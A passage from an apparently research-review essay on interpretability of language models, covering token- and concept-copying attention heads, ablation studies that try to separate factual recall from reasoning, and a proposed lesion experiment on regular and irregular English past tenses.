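over 1,024 names and phrases. The patch goes in one position before "w". A head that copies single tokens would be carrying "w" at that point, which is already in the prompt and so gives no help with "ax". A head that makes "ax" more likely is probably carrying information about the whole word. To find token-copying heads, the researchers replaced "waxwing" with random tokens and measured the effect on the first of them.

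Any one head has a tiny effect. The highest-scoring concept head in Llama-2-7b scores 0.0011, meaning it raises the probability of the later token by about a tenth of a percentage point. Its score is roughly ten times that of the next head. These scores are useful for ranking heads, but they don't show that any single head copies words.

To test whether some heads copy several tokens at once without treating them as a word, Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head promoted the second of several random tokens. In all four models they tested, the largest effect was at most a third as large as for real names and phrases. Few heads ranked near the top for both.

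The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane". Earlier work found that models tend to gather information about a whole word at its last token. Across all the heads in Llama-2-7b, the token-copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept-copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the end of the word. Both correlations are moderate, and a few heads do both kinds of copying.

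### What the model loses

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top-ranked heads of each type by replacing each head's output with its average over 1,024 unrelated documents. Each test prompt contained a numbered list of ten words and a second list with the answers for the first nine. The models had to produce the first token of the tenth answer. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
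|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalizing words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest with about 80 concept heads disabled, out of the model's 1,024 heads. Differences in task difficulty can't easily explain both columns. The intact model already did poorly on synonyms, so one would expect general damage to affect them early, but disabling the token heads did not do so. This is a double dissociation, like the one from Doshi's pruning.

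The model can copy an English word by either route, so neither lesion harms that task much. The separation was weaker but still visible when every word was a single token. Token heads may help with meaning then, since the token and the word are the same unit.

The separation was less clear in the other models. Llama-3-8b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, except that it seemed to use both kinds of head to capitalize words. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling the concept heads also harmed the model's ability to copy nonsense, so the two groups' functions may overlap more. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling the concept heads still harmed tasks that depend on meaning much more than the others. But disabling the token heads also harmed performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms, so the dissociation holds only for the concept heads.

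Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for Pythia. They suggest that its two kinds of head may be partly fused because it trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models trained on at least two trillion. Some of OLMo-2's top concept heads copied single tokens earlier in training, which weakly supports this. But Pythia differs from the other models in more than the amount of training, so repeating the ablations on OLMo-2's public early checkpoints would be a better test.

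### Paraphrasing instead of copying

Disabling a model's token heads can stop it from copying a sentence word for word. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b the same literary sentence twice and let it continue. The intact model copied the sentence again. With the top 32 token heads disabled, it wrote "comments on his lines" instead of "comments to his lines", replaced "in many cases" with "many times", and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b, with its token heads disabled in the same way, turned a four-line Python loop into a single line that does the same thing.

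Some paraphrases were less faithful. In OLMo-2's, the narrator had reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments on them, and in Pythia's, he reported being "in agreement with them", which is not in the original. Llama-3-8b was also the only model whose rewritten code was equivalent to the loop. When the models lose the wording, they keep much of the meaning but not all of it.

Copying English words is also less reliable than the table suggests. When the models had to reproduce a whole list of English words instead of just the tenth, Llama-3-8b reproduced the words without the numbers. Llama-2-7b wrote sentences containing the words, and OLMo-2 and Pythia reproduced none of them. The nine answers already in the prompt must have helped a good deal in the main test.

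On the project's website, Feucht and colleagues describe the lesion as "giving the model deep dyslexia". The paraphrases resemble reading "canary" as "parrot", but G.R. could copy newspaper paragraphs correctly, which the damaged models can't do. He had trouble turning print into speech. After copying "Put five shillings on a good horse", he read it aloud as "Five bob . . . best horse". The results on word lists are closer to phonological dyslexia, since Llama-2-7b could still copy familiar words but not nonsense.

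### Do concept heads carry meaning?

Translation could fail because the model has lost the meaning of the word or because it no longer has the information that the task is to translate. The second possibility is serious because, in both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function vector head, a type of head that carries information about the task, such as "give the opposite". Disabling the concept heads therefore also removes some information about the task, and disabling function vector heads harms translation too.

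Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two possibilities by patching. They took the outputs of the concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the patch had changed the meaning but not the language. Patching function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one changed the language instead, and the model gave the original word in English. This second effect didn't appear for every set of languages. Still, the experiment is good evidence that concept heads carry meanings, and it doesn't depend on damaging the model.

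Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the same heads to separate two kinds of information within a single vector. A head's value weights V and output weights O determine what it can extract from a vector and add to the residual stream. The researchers combined the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b into one matrix:

L = sum of O × V over the 80 heads

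They applied L to the vectors for a set of words and checked whether "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" was closest to "Beijing". Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the original vectors. A matrix built from the token heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Both matrices could handle noun plurals, but only the token matrix could handle verb endings like the one in "searches".

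Of the results on copying, this one is the most relevant to the past tense. It suggests that the model represents some regular endings more as part of a word's form than as part of its meaning. But Feucht, Wallace and Bau didn't compare regular and irregular verbs, so their results don't show whether the model represents "went" and "walked" differently in this respect.

### Wording and meaning

At least in the Llama models, the token heads and the concept heads both meet the definition of a separate route. Nobody built this division into the models, so two partly independent routes can develop in a single network with a single training objective. How the work is divided also depends on the network's other components. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with an added copying component. These models copied better than ordinary models but developed only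 four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

Both routes, however, copy information from one place in the prompt to another. The token route copies the wording and the concept route copies the meaning. Neither is a store of facts, so the two routes don't correspond to facts and rules. Copying also has no equivalent of "went", a word that the token route would get wrong and the concept route would have to correct. The experiments therefore can't distinguish switching between routes from one route overriding the other.

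The OLMo-2 edit is evidence against a simple link between token heads and verbatim memorization, and between concept heads and factual memorization. Merullo and colleagues stopped almost all recitation of training text by changing only MLP layers, so intact token heads are not enough for recitation. The edited model also did nearly as well as before on trivia questions that came with a source text, as one would expect if it could still copy answers from the prompt.

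Translation draws on stored knowledge, since a model has to learn one by one which French words match which English ones. But the concept heads may only carry that knowledge to where the model uses it. Disabling them could then block access to a word's meaning without erasing it, much as the model that scored 0.0% on a list of capitals still stored the capitals.

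## Ablations that try to separate recall from reasoning

A model can copy text from its prompt, but to name the capital of France unaided it needs information stored in its weights. Since 2021, many researchers have looked for that information in the MLP layers. If some parts of a model store facts and others do the reasoning, an ablation should be able to remove either ability without the other. Several teams have reported such separations, but most sorted tasks by subject or type of question rather than by whether the model had to recall a stored answer or apply a rule.

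### Locating facts and editing them

In 2021, Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as memories made of keys and values. A neuron's incoming weights are the key, which responds to a certain pattern in the text. Its outgoing weights are the value, which the layer adds to the residual stream when the key responds. In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to locate individual facts. They added random noise to the name in a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The results suggested that the facts were stored in MLP layers in the middle of the model, and the researchers could change a fact by rewriting part of one such layer.

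A successful edit is weak evidence that it changed the place where the model stored the fact, because an edit can also succeed by adding a new answer that outweighs the old one. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the places identified as storing a fact did not predict which layers were best to edit.

A harder test is whether an edit also changes the answers that depend on the edited fact. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. Edited models often fail this test on benchmarks such as MQuAKE, as Niu notes in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026).

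To find the reason, Niu trained small transformers on about 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions, like Du and colleagues' question about the crush of Adam's mentor. One model was an ordinary 12-layer transformer, and another ran the same three layers four times. Niu also built a version of each with a separate memory, which the model read from three times while computing an answer.

Niu changed one fact at a time and asked two-step questions that started from it. When the edit changed the fact itself, the two-step answer changed to match in 86% of cases for the looped model with a memory and 81% for the ordinary model with a memory. Without a memory, it did so in 13% of cases for the looped model and 1% for the ordinary model. Every direct edit worked in the two models without a memory, so failed edits can't explain the difference.

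The ordinary transformer could answer two-step questions from its training but was near chance on new ones. It had probably memorized the training answers rather than working them out. If so, those answers would not depend on the fact Niu edited. A model can therefore answer a reasoning question correctly from recall, and editing one of the facts involved is a way to test whether it did.

In the models with a memory, an edit carries over to two-step answers because the model rereads the edited place when working them out. But Niu built that memory into the design, so the experiment doesn't show that pretrained language models store each fact in one place that later steps reread.

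### A double dissociation from 60 prompts

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim to have separated recall from reasoning in a pretrained model, in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They recorded activity in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, while it processed 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. They then disabled the parts that were more active for one kind of prompt. Disabling the recall parts lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered it by 14% on reasoning and 3% on recall. Random ablations of the same size lowered accuracy by 2% on each.

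These results look like a double dissociation, and the random ablations are a useful control. But 15% of 30 questions is only four or five questions. A drop of 2% is less than one question, so the figures must be averages over several runs or subsets. The researchers also used the same small set of prompts to choose which parts to ablate and to measure the damage.

The two kinds of prompt differ in much more than the need for recall. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. This second question is almost three times as long and contains its own answer, which the model could copy. Other reasoning prompts are puzzles from linguistics competitions, which require the model to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated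 sentences. Parts of the model that respond to long prompts, unfamiliar words or answers in the text would therefore look like parts for reasoning.

The number of specialized parts supports this suspicion. Fartale and colleagues found a significant preference for one kind of prompt in 74% of the attention heads and about a third of the MLP neurons. It is unlikely that so much of a general-purpose model is devoted to the difference between recall and reasoning. More likely, many of these parts respond to some obvious difference between the two sets of prompts.

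The paper is also inconsistent about which layers serve recall and which serve reasoning. According to the text, layers 0 to 6 mainly serve recall and layers 17 to 27 mainly serve reasoning. But the table of consistently specialized layers lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, and it includes layers 17, 19 and 25 for recall. The abstract reports a consistent pattern across three families of models, but the experiments used only Qwen, and the conclusion mentions Llama and Mistral as future work. The lesion scores could still be right, but they need to be replicated with many more prompts, matched for length and for whether they contain the answer.

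### Four domains of thought

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It tests six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, most with around 1,000 items. The tasks fall into four domains that depend on different brain networks in people: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

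Each item comes in two versions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers gave each MLP neuron a score:

score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer would shift if the neuron's activation changed slightly. A neuron scores highly only if both factors are large. One that responds to the difference between "key" and "keys" but doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are" gets a score near zero. Because the two versions of an item have the same length and nearly the same wording, this method is much less likely than a comparison of unrelated prompts to pick up irrelevant differences.

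Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task. While the model did a second task, they replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative version of that second task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Source of the disturbed neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop in other domains |
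|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, but the overall pattern appeared in all six models. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to compare a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. It made grammatical errors but got the physics right when its language neurons were disabled, and it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were disabled.

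Similar wording within a domain explains some of the grouping, but probably not all. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by shared neurons, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping them by sentence similarity scored at most 0.39. Some of the large drops within formal reasoning may come from near-duplicates, since nine of its 20 tasks are arithmetic, and several of those contain the same problems written in digits and in words.

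The size of the separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers disturb. In Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within a domain was nine times the drop across domains when they disturbed the top 0.1% of neurons, but only 2.6 times when they disturbed the top 5%. The domains seem to have specialized neurons at the top of the ranking but share many of the less important ones.

These are good reasons to think that large models handle grammar and physics with partly different neurons. But most subjects require both facts and rules. To predict whether a flashlight beam will reflect off charcoal, for example, a model has to know something about charcoal and apply it to the scene. The accuracy drops could look the same whether each domain has separate parts for storing facts and applying rules or a single graded system that does both.

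None of the 46 tasks tests recall of a plain fact, such as a capital city. The closest is a category test in which the model has to complete "sapphires, and other" with "gems". Han and colleagues put this test in the language domain, together with regular plurals, irregular plurals and the plurals of made-up words. The comparison that matters most for the past-tense debate, between regular and irregular forms, therefore falls within one domain, and in their main analysis they treat overlap within a domain as a sign of a single system.

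Even a large overlap between regular and irregular plurals in these tests would not show that both take the same route. In a typical irregular item, the prompt is "Some customers know these" and the model has to favour "men" over "man". Neither word is in the prompt, so the model never has to turn "man" into "men". The alternative version replaces "these" with "this", so the method favours neurons that register whether the next noun should be plural. A model needs that information for "boys" as much as for "men". It could still have a separate store of irregular forms that it uses only when it has to inflect a given word.

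### Grammar, reasoning and capital cities

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) did include a plain test of facts in an earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They compared "formal" tasks, which concern the form of language, with "functional" ones, which use language to reason or convey knowledge. The five formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and plurals of made-up words. The functional ones included naming capitals, keeping track of objects in boxes and choosing a year later than a given one.

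The researchers searched five models with two to eight billion parameters for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on each task. These circuits consist of connections between attention heads, MLP layers and the model's input and output. If formal tasks shared a system, their circuits should have many connections in common. The median overlap between two formal circuits was 15%, only slightly more than the 11% between a formal circuit and a functional one.

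Hanna and colleagues then measured whether one task's circuit could perform another task:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (whole model's score − corrupted score)

The corrupted score is the model's performance when every activation comes from an altered prompt with a different answer. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 performs the task as well as the whole model. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when a circuit for one formal task was tested on another formal task, and 0.14 when both tasks were functional. When one task was formal and the other functional, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. Circuits transferred better within a group than across groups, but even within a group they recovered only a small part of the model's performance.

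The researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to formed their own group, separate from the grammar and reasoning tasks. This is consistent with a separate route for facts. However, each task is the reverse of the other, so the two would be expected to group together in almost any model. A stronger test would include facts on unrelated subjects and check whether they fall into the same group as the capitals.

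The same experiments count against a simple version of the idea that models store facts in MLP layers. Every circuit included every MLP layer, whether the task was to name a capital or to make a verb agree with its subject. Different neurons within a layer could still serve different functions, as Han and colleagues later found. Their sets of neurons were far smaller than the circuits of Hanna and colleagues, which had to reproduce most of the model's performance. This difference may explain why Han and colleagues found a clear separation while Hanna and colleagues found little.

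The abstract of the first version, from March 2025, describes a single network for formal tasks as "elusive" and suggests only that these tasks "may" share mechanisms. The main text is firmer, because the formal tasks grouped together more clearly when the researchers repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons instead of connections. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) published the study in *Computational Linguistics*, and Han and colleagues cite that version for "some degree of separation". The 2025 measurements support that description, but they don't show that grammar has one undivided system of its own.

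### Lesions to attention and MLP weights

Another way to test whether MLP layers store knowledge is to damage them and see what goes wrong in the model's writing. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, did this with five models of about one billion parameters. They set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix to zero, gave the damaged model short language tests, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label symptoms of aphasia in the answers.

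The symptoms of MLP lesions and attention lesions differed consistently, but only slightly. The differences should have been large if MLP layers held words and facts while attention handled grammar. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. MLP lesions led to more unclear meaning, stock phrases and departures from the topic, while attention lesions affected fluency and the sound structure of words relatively more.

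The vaguer content after MLP lesions weakly supports the older idea. Trouble finding words, which is common in people with aphasia and might seem a better sign of a damaged store, appeared in only 0.3% of the models' responses, compared with 22.2% of the human ones. The comparison may be unfair, because a language model always outputs some token. A model that can't retrieve a word will produce a vague or wrong one instead of pausing.

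The models most often omitted word endings and function words after damage to their earliest layers, and many semantic symptoms also peaked after damage to the first half of the model. This doesn't fit a simple split between early layers for recall and late layers for reasoning, but Roll and colleagues scored language symptoms and did not compare facts with rules. Damage to a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model caused no detectable symptoms, so the results from smaller models may not hold for larger ones.

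### When damage to memory looks like damage to reasoning

All these experiments rely on the assumption that damaging a part of the model most harms the task that part performs. Niu's looped model with a memory is a good test of this assumption because its designer knows which part is the memory. The memory consists of 128 small networks called experts. Each time the model uses it, a router picks two experts and adds their output to the residual stream.

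Niu deleted random portions of the experts' weights and tested the model on the single facts from its training and on two-step questions that were new to it. The table shows average accuracy over five trained models.

| Share of expert weights deleted | Single facts | New two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| 25% | 0.997 | 0.524 |
| 50% | 0.791 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 0.116 | 0.001 |

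After the smallest lesion, the model could still recall nearly every fact but lost about a third of its accuracy on two-step questions. A researcher who saw only this result and didn't know what the experts were could reasonably have concluded that the lesion had hit a reasoning circuit. Fartale and colleagues reported the same pattern for their reasoning parts, with a large loss on reasoning and almost none on recall.

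A two-step question requires two facts, so some extra loss of accuracy is unavoidable. But if lookups failed only as often as they do for single facts, and nothing else went wrong, accuracy on two-step questions would have been about 0.80 after the 25% lesion and about 0.51 after the 50% lesion. It was actually 0.524 and 0.020.

One likely reason is that accuracy on single facts can miss partial damage. Suppose the correct answer's score leads the next best by 5 points before the lesion and by 1 point after it. The model still answers correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change. In a two-step question, the result of the first lookup stays a vector, which the model uses to find the second fact. If the lesion has distorted that vector, the router may pick the wrong expert, or the right expert may return the wrong answer. Disabling the router reduced accuracy on single facts to 0.013, so it is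 certainly critical, even though it has only about 0.15% as many weights as the memory.

The experts may also help combine facts, in which case the lesion damaged reasoning directly. The two-step questions were also harder. The model had seen all the single facts in training, but the two-step questions were new, and even the intact model got almost a fifth of them wrong. Niu found no lesion that removed single facts and spared two-step questions, so these results would also be expected if damage impairs the harder task first.

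Hidden damage of this kind could also have contributed to the loss of arithmetic in OLMo-2. If that model relies on memorized sums, slight damage to several of them could spoil a long calculation even if the model still got each sum right when tested on it alone. This explanation fits the puzzles and continent questions that Fartale and colleagues used less well, because those prompts supply most of the facts.

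## A test that could settle the question

Fartale and colleagues compared prompts of very different lengths, and Niu's two-step questions were harder than single facts. Either difference could make a lesion look selective when it isn't. English verbs allow a fairer comparison, because "walked" and "went" can complete the same sentence. Researchers already have the tools to make this comparison on an open model.

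### The model and the items

The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which Merullo and colleagues edited, would be a good choice because its training text is searchable. *OLMoTrace* (2025) puts the data for a larger model in the family at 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text and 34 billion from a later stage. The search tool Infini-gram counts how often an exact string occurs in the pretraining text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) warns that these counts are minimums, since they miss variants with different punctuation and don't cover the later stage. A failed search can also look like a count of zero, so researchers should check that the index finds a phrase they know is there.

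Each prompt would supply the verb, as in "Every day they go. Yesterday they also", because scores for improbable verbs are noisy. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that after "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70m gave "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005, although it doesn't make such mistakes with likely verbs.

The experiment needs irregular verbs, regular verbs and nonce verbs. The nonce verbs should be new, because "rick" and even "goed" appear in published work on language learning, which may be in the model's training data. Every irregular verb needs a regular partner whose past tense is about as common, as long and as easy for the intact model. The margin between the log probabilities of the right answer and the best wrong one is a good measure of difficulty, since accuracy alone can't separate two verbs that the model always gets right. Nonce verbs have no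 frequency to match, so the set should also include very rare regular verbs.

A parallel set would test whether the results extend beyond grammar. Capital cities could serve as the facts and short sums as the rule-governed items, matched in the same way. Some capitals, like irregular verbs, are exceptions to a pattern. A country's capital is usually its largest city, so someone who relied on that pattern would name Sydney instead of Canberra. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) already reports ablations using the same method for facts about countries, such as China's capital, and for the past tense of "hide".

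If the test gives a clear result, researchers could repeat it on newer models. In *Introducing Olmicro*, Wiggers (2026) announced five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Running the test on their intermediate checkpoints would show when in training any separation develops.

### One token or several

A common regular form such as "walked" is often a single token, like "went", so the model can produce it without attaching "-ed" to a stem. It might produce both words the same way, by adding a general past-tense direction to the verb's vector. Researchers who tested only such words might find no difference between regular and irregular verbs, and still not know how the model inflects a verb it has never seen.

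The usual ways of selecting items make this problem worse. *FishBack* (2026), a study of methods for steering models, uses pairs such as "run" and "ran", but only when both forms are single tokens. This makes the probabilities easy to compare but would exclude nearly all nonce verbs.

Nonce words can also fail to test the rule. In one item from Han and colleagues, the model must give the plural of the made-up word "utmesition". The correct continuation changes from "ition" to "itions", and the model can treat each as a single piece, so it never has to add "-s" as a separate step. The same would happen with a nonce verb if the tokenizer put the end of the stem and "-ed" into one token.

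The experiment should therefore vary regularity and tokenization separately:

| | Past tense is one token | Past tense is several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Common verbs such as "walked" | Rare and nonce verbs, with "ed" as a separate token |
| Irregular | Common verbs such as "went" | Rare verbs such as "forsook", if the tokenizer splits them |

If a lesion harms "went" and "walked" equally but spares the words in the right-hand column, it has probably damaged the retrieval of whole tokens. If it harms both irregular groups and spares both regular ones, regularity is the better explanation. English has few irregular forms that tokenizers split, so results for that group will be the least certain. Repeating the test on a model that reads individual letters or bytes would avoid the problem.

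### What each hypothesis predicts

| Measure | Switching | Override | Graded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a probe find "goed" while the model outputs "went"? | No, not in any layer | Yes, in the middle layers but not the last | Partly, and more for rarer irregular verbs |
| Where does the stored form appear? | Soon after the model identifies the verb, with no regular form before it | Late, after the regular form | Gradually, alongside the regular form |
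| What happens if researchers disable the parts that favour "went"? | The model gives no reliable answer, perhaps repeating "go" | It outputs "goed" and still outputs "walked" | Errors depend on frequency and similar verbs, and some regular verbs suffer too |
| Does frequency affect regular forms? | Only those common enough for the model to have stored them | Only those common enough for the model to have stored them | Yes, and most of all among rare forms |

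No single row is enough to settle the question. The frequency row can't distinguish switching from override. A "goed" error after a lesion may not distinguish them either, since the lesion could have disabled the switch. The probe would help, because only override predicts a clear trace of "goed" before the lesion.

A weak trace would be harder to interpret because it could come from a graded system or from blocking, which stops the rule before it finishes. The frequency row would help to tell these apart, because blocking makes the same prediction there as switching and override, while a graded system makes a different one. The experiments with wrong sums favour a version of override, but pretrained models may treat verbs differently.

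### Looking for "goed"

"Goed" is unlikely to be a single token, so the logit lens can't read it directly from the model's activations. A probe trained on regular verbs to decode the regular past tense could produce "goed" even if the model never did, because the activations for "go" in a past-tense sentence contain both the verb and the tense, and the probe could have learned to combine them. For a similar reason, Du and colleagues used the logit lens as well as a probe in their addition task.

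It would be safer to train a narrower probe on the last layer to tell whether the model is about to produce a regular or an irregular past tense. The probe could not succeed by detecting tense alone, because every training prompt calls for the past. Researchers would then apply it, without retraining, to earlier layers and to irregular verbs it had not seen. If the model applies the regular rule first and then overrides it with a stored form, the probe should classify "go" as regular in some middle layer and as irregular in the last.

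The probe might label any vector from a middle layer "regular." To rule this out, researchers should check that it does not give present-tense prompts that label. It must also detect regular verbs in that layer, or its failure to detect "goed" would be uninformative. A copy of the probe trained on random labels should do no better than chance on new verbs.

Spelling offers a check that needs no probe. Suppose the model has to spell the past tense of "hurt" one letter at a time. It should stop after "h-u-r-t", whereas the regular form "hurted" continues with "e", which copying the verb can't produce. If the logit lens shows "e" ahead of stopping in the middle layers, but not when the model spells the present tense, the regular ending has probably been active. Spelling may use different parts of the model than ordinary writing does, so this result would support the probe's result but not replace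 it.

A probe may also read information that the model does not use. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus. A single direction in the networks' activity accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of motion, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

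Researchers therefore also need to test the effect of deleting the direction that the probe found for "-ed". If disabling the memory turns "went" into "goed", they can disable the memory again and also delete this direction in the middle layers. If the override account is right, "goed" should then become much less likely, while deleting a random direction instead should have little effect.

### What to put in place of an activation

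Disabling a component means replacing its activation with another value. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 5 and an activation of 7 when the verb is "go". Zero ablation sets it to 0. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that this removes both the average and the variation around it, and that later layers may depend on the average for every verb. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 5, which removes only the 2 that is specific to "go". Counterfactual ablation replaces the 7 with the neuron's activation on a matched prompt that has a different answer.

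The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the kind of input researchers had used to find them, but only when the replacement activations came from other individual prompts. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation across grammatical tasks had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five models but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

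For verbs, researchers need to choose the source of the replacement activations as carefully as the replacement method. Activations from a present-tense prompt would remove the past-tense information, which regular verbs need too. Activations from a prompt with "come" might push the model towards "came". An average over regular verbs could itself supply the "-ed", which researchers might then mistake for evidence of a hidden rule. An average over past-tense prompts with equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs is a reasonable choice. Researchers could also vary the proportion and check whether the number of "goed" errors changes.

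Swapping activations can push a model out of its normal range even when each value is normal on its own. Suppose a model's normal activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain the problem. The shift is often harmless because later layers may ignore it, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses.

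In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models and made sure none was active on the test prompts. They then trained interventions to change each model's choice between "he" and "she". When the pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through those pathways.

Unmodified models gave less cause for concern. Successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia almost never depended on unusual activity in later neurons, but in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one restricted method's successes on subject-verb agreement did. In the verb experiment, researchers could hold later neurons within their normal ranges and check whether the lesioned model still produces "goed". This check is less reliable when each neuron stays within its range but their combination is unusual.

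### How large, how specific and in which directions

Every lesion needs to be compared with a random lesion of the same size. In the study of syntactic agreement, mean ablation of the 1% of units most relevant to a task lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average. Ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, nearly three quarters as much.

The random lesion should also contain the same kinds of component as the targeted one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) matched its random lesions this way and added a stricter test, which compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, ablating the task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 points more with another. A random control alone would not have revealed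 how small these differences were, because ablating the circuits did more damage than random lesions on most tasks.

Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half the examples. In the verb experiment, ablating whole layers may therefore be too coarse, while ablating single neurons may miss what the verbs have in common. Researchers should use half of the verbs to choose which parts to ablate and the other half to measure the damage.

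Researchers should also vary the severity of each lesion, as Roll and colleagues did, and repeat partial lesions with different random choices of weights. A mild lesion may seem selective only because the harder items fail first. If matching has worked, irregular verbs should not be the first to fail after a random lesion of any size. Recording the margin between answers would reveal damage too small to affect accuracy.

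Researchers should test subspaces, which are sets of directions in the activations, as well as neurons. Saha and colleagues looked for separate parts by dividing up the neurons, then by rotating the axes before dividing the activity, and finally by letting the axes stretch and tilt as well. In one kind of recurrent network, they found no double dissociation between two tasks when they chose neurons, but they found a clear one with both kinds of subspace.

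Saha and colleagues tested, on ten of the networks that judged motion and colour, whether a search this flexible can create a separation where none exists. The subspaces they found scored 0.261 on average on an index of double dissociation, compared with 0.0009 for random subspaces of comparable flexibility and 0.010 for a search with shuffled training targets. The verb experiment should include both controls.

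### The dissociation index

Saha and colleagues define their double dissociation index as

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy that the two lesions cause on their target tasks, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops that each lesion causes on the other lesion's target task. The index is the smaller of S₁ and S₂ minus the larger of C₁ and C₂, or 0 if that difference is negative.

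The accuracies in this table are invented. Lesion A targets irregular verbs and lesion B targets the rule.

| | Nonce verbs with regular endings | Irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 98% | 96% |
| After lesion A | 95% | 40% |
| After lesion B | 50% | 90% |

Lesion A lowers accuracy by 56 points on irregular verbs and 3 on nonce verbs. Lesion B lowers it by 48 points on nonce verbs and 6 on irregular ones. So

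DDI = min(0.56, 0.48) − max(0.03, 0.06) = 0.42

Saha and colleagues obtained index values of 0.59 to 0.73 for their most clearly divided recurrent networks. In language models, they tested whether one subspace grouped sentences by grammar and another by meaning, but they didn't measure how lesions affected behaviour or calculate the index. Nobody therefore knows what value is typical of a language model, and the best comparison would be the index from random lesions in the same model.

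The invented results rule out a single resource shared by both tasks, even one that affects them differently, as long as having more of it never makes performance on either task worse. The model does worse on irregular verbs after lesion A than after lesion B, so lesion A must leave less of the resource. But the model does better on nonce verbs after lesion A, so lesion A must also leave more of it, which is a contradiction. This argument holds whichever task is harder. With 100 verbs of each kind, gaps of 45 and 50 points are also far too large to be chance.

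These results still don't prove that there are two modules. Plaut's reading network showed this for concrete and abstract words. Suppose the model has two pools of components and uses both for every verb. It adds the two pools' support for the correct form, subtracts a threshold and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function. Lesion A removes pool A and lesion B removes pool B.

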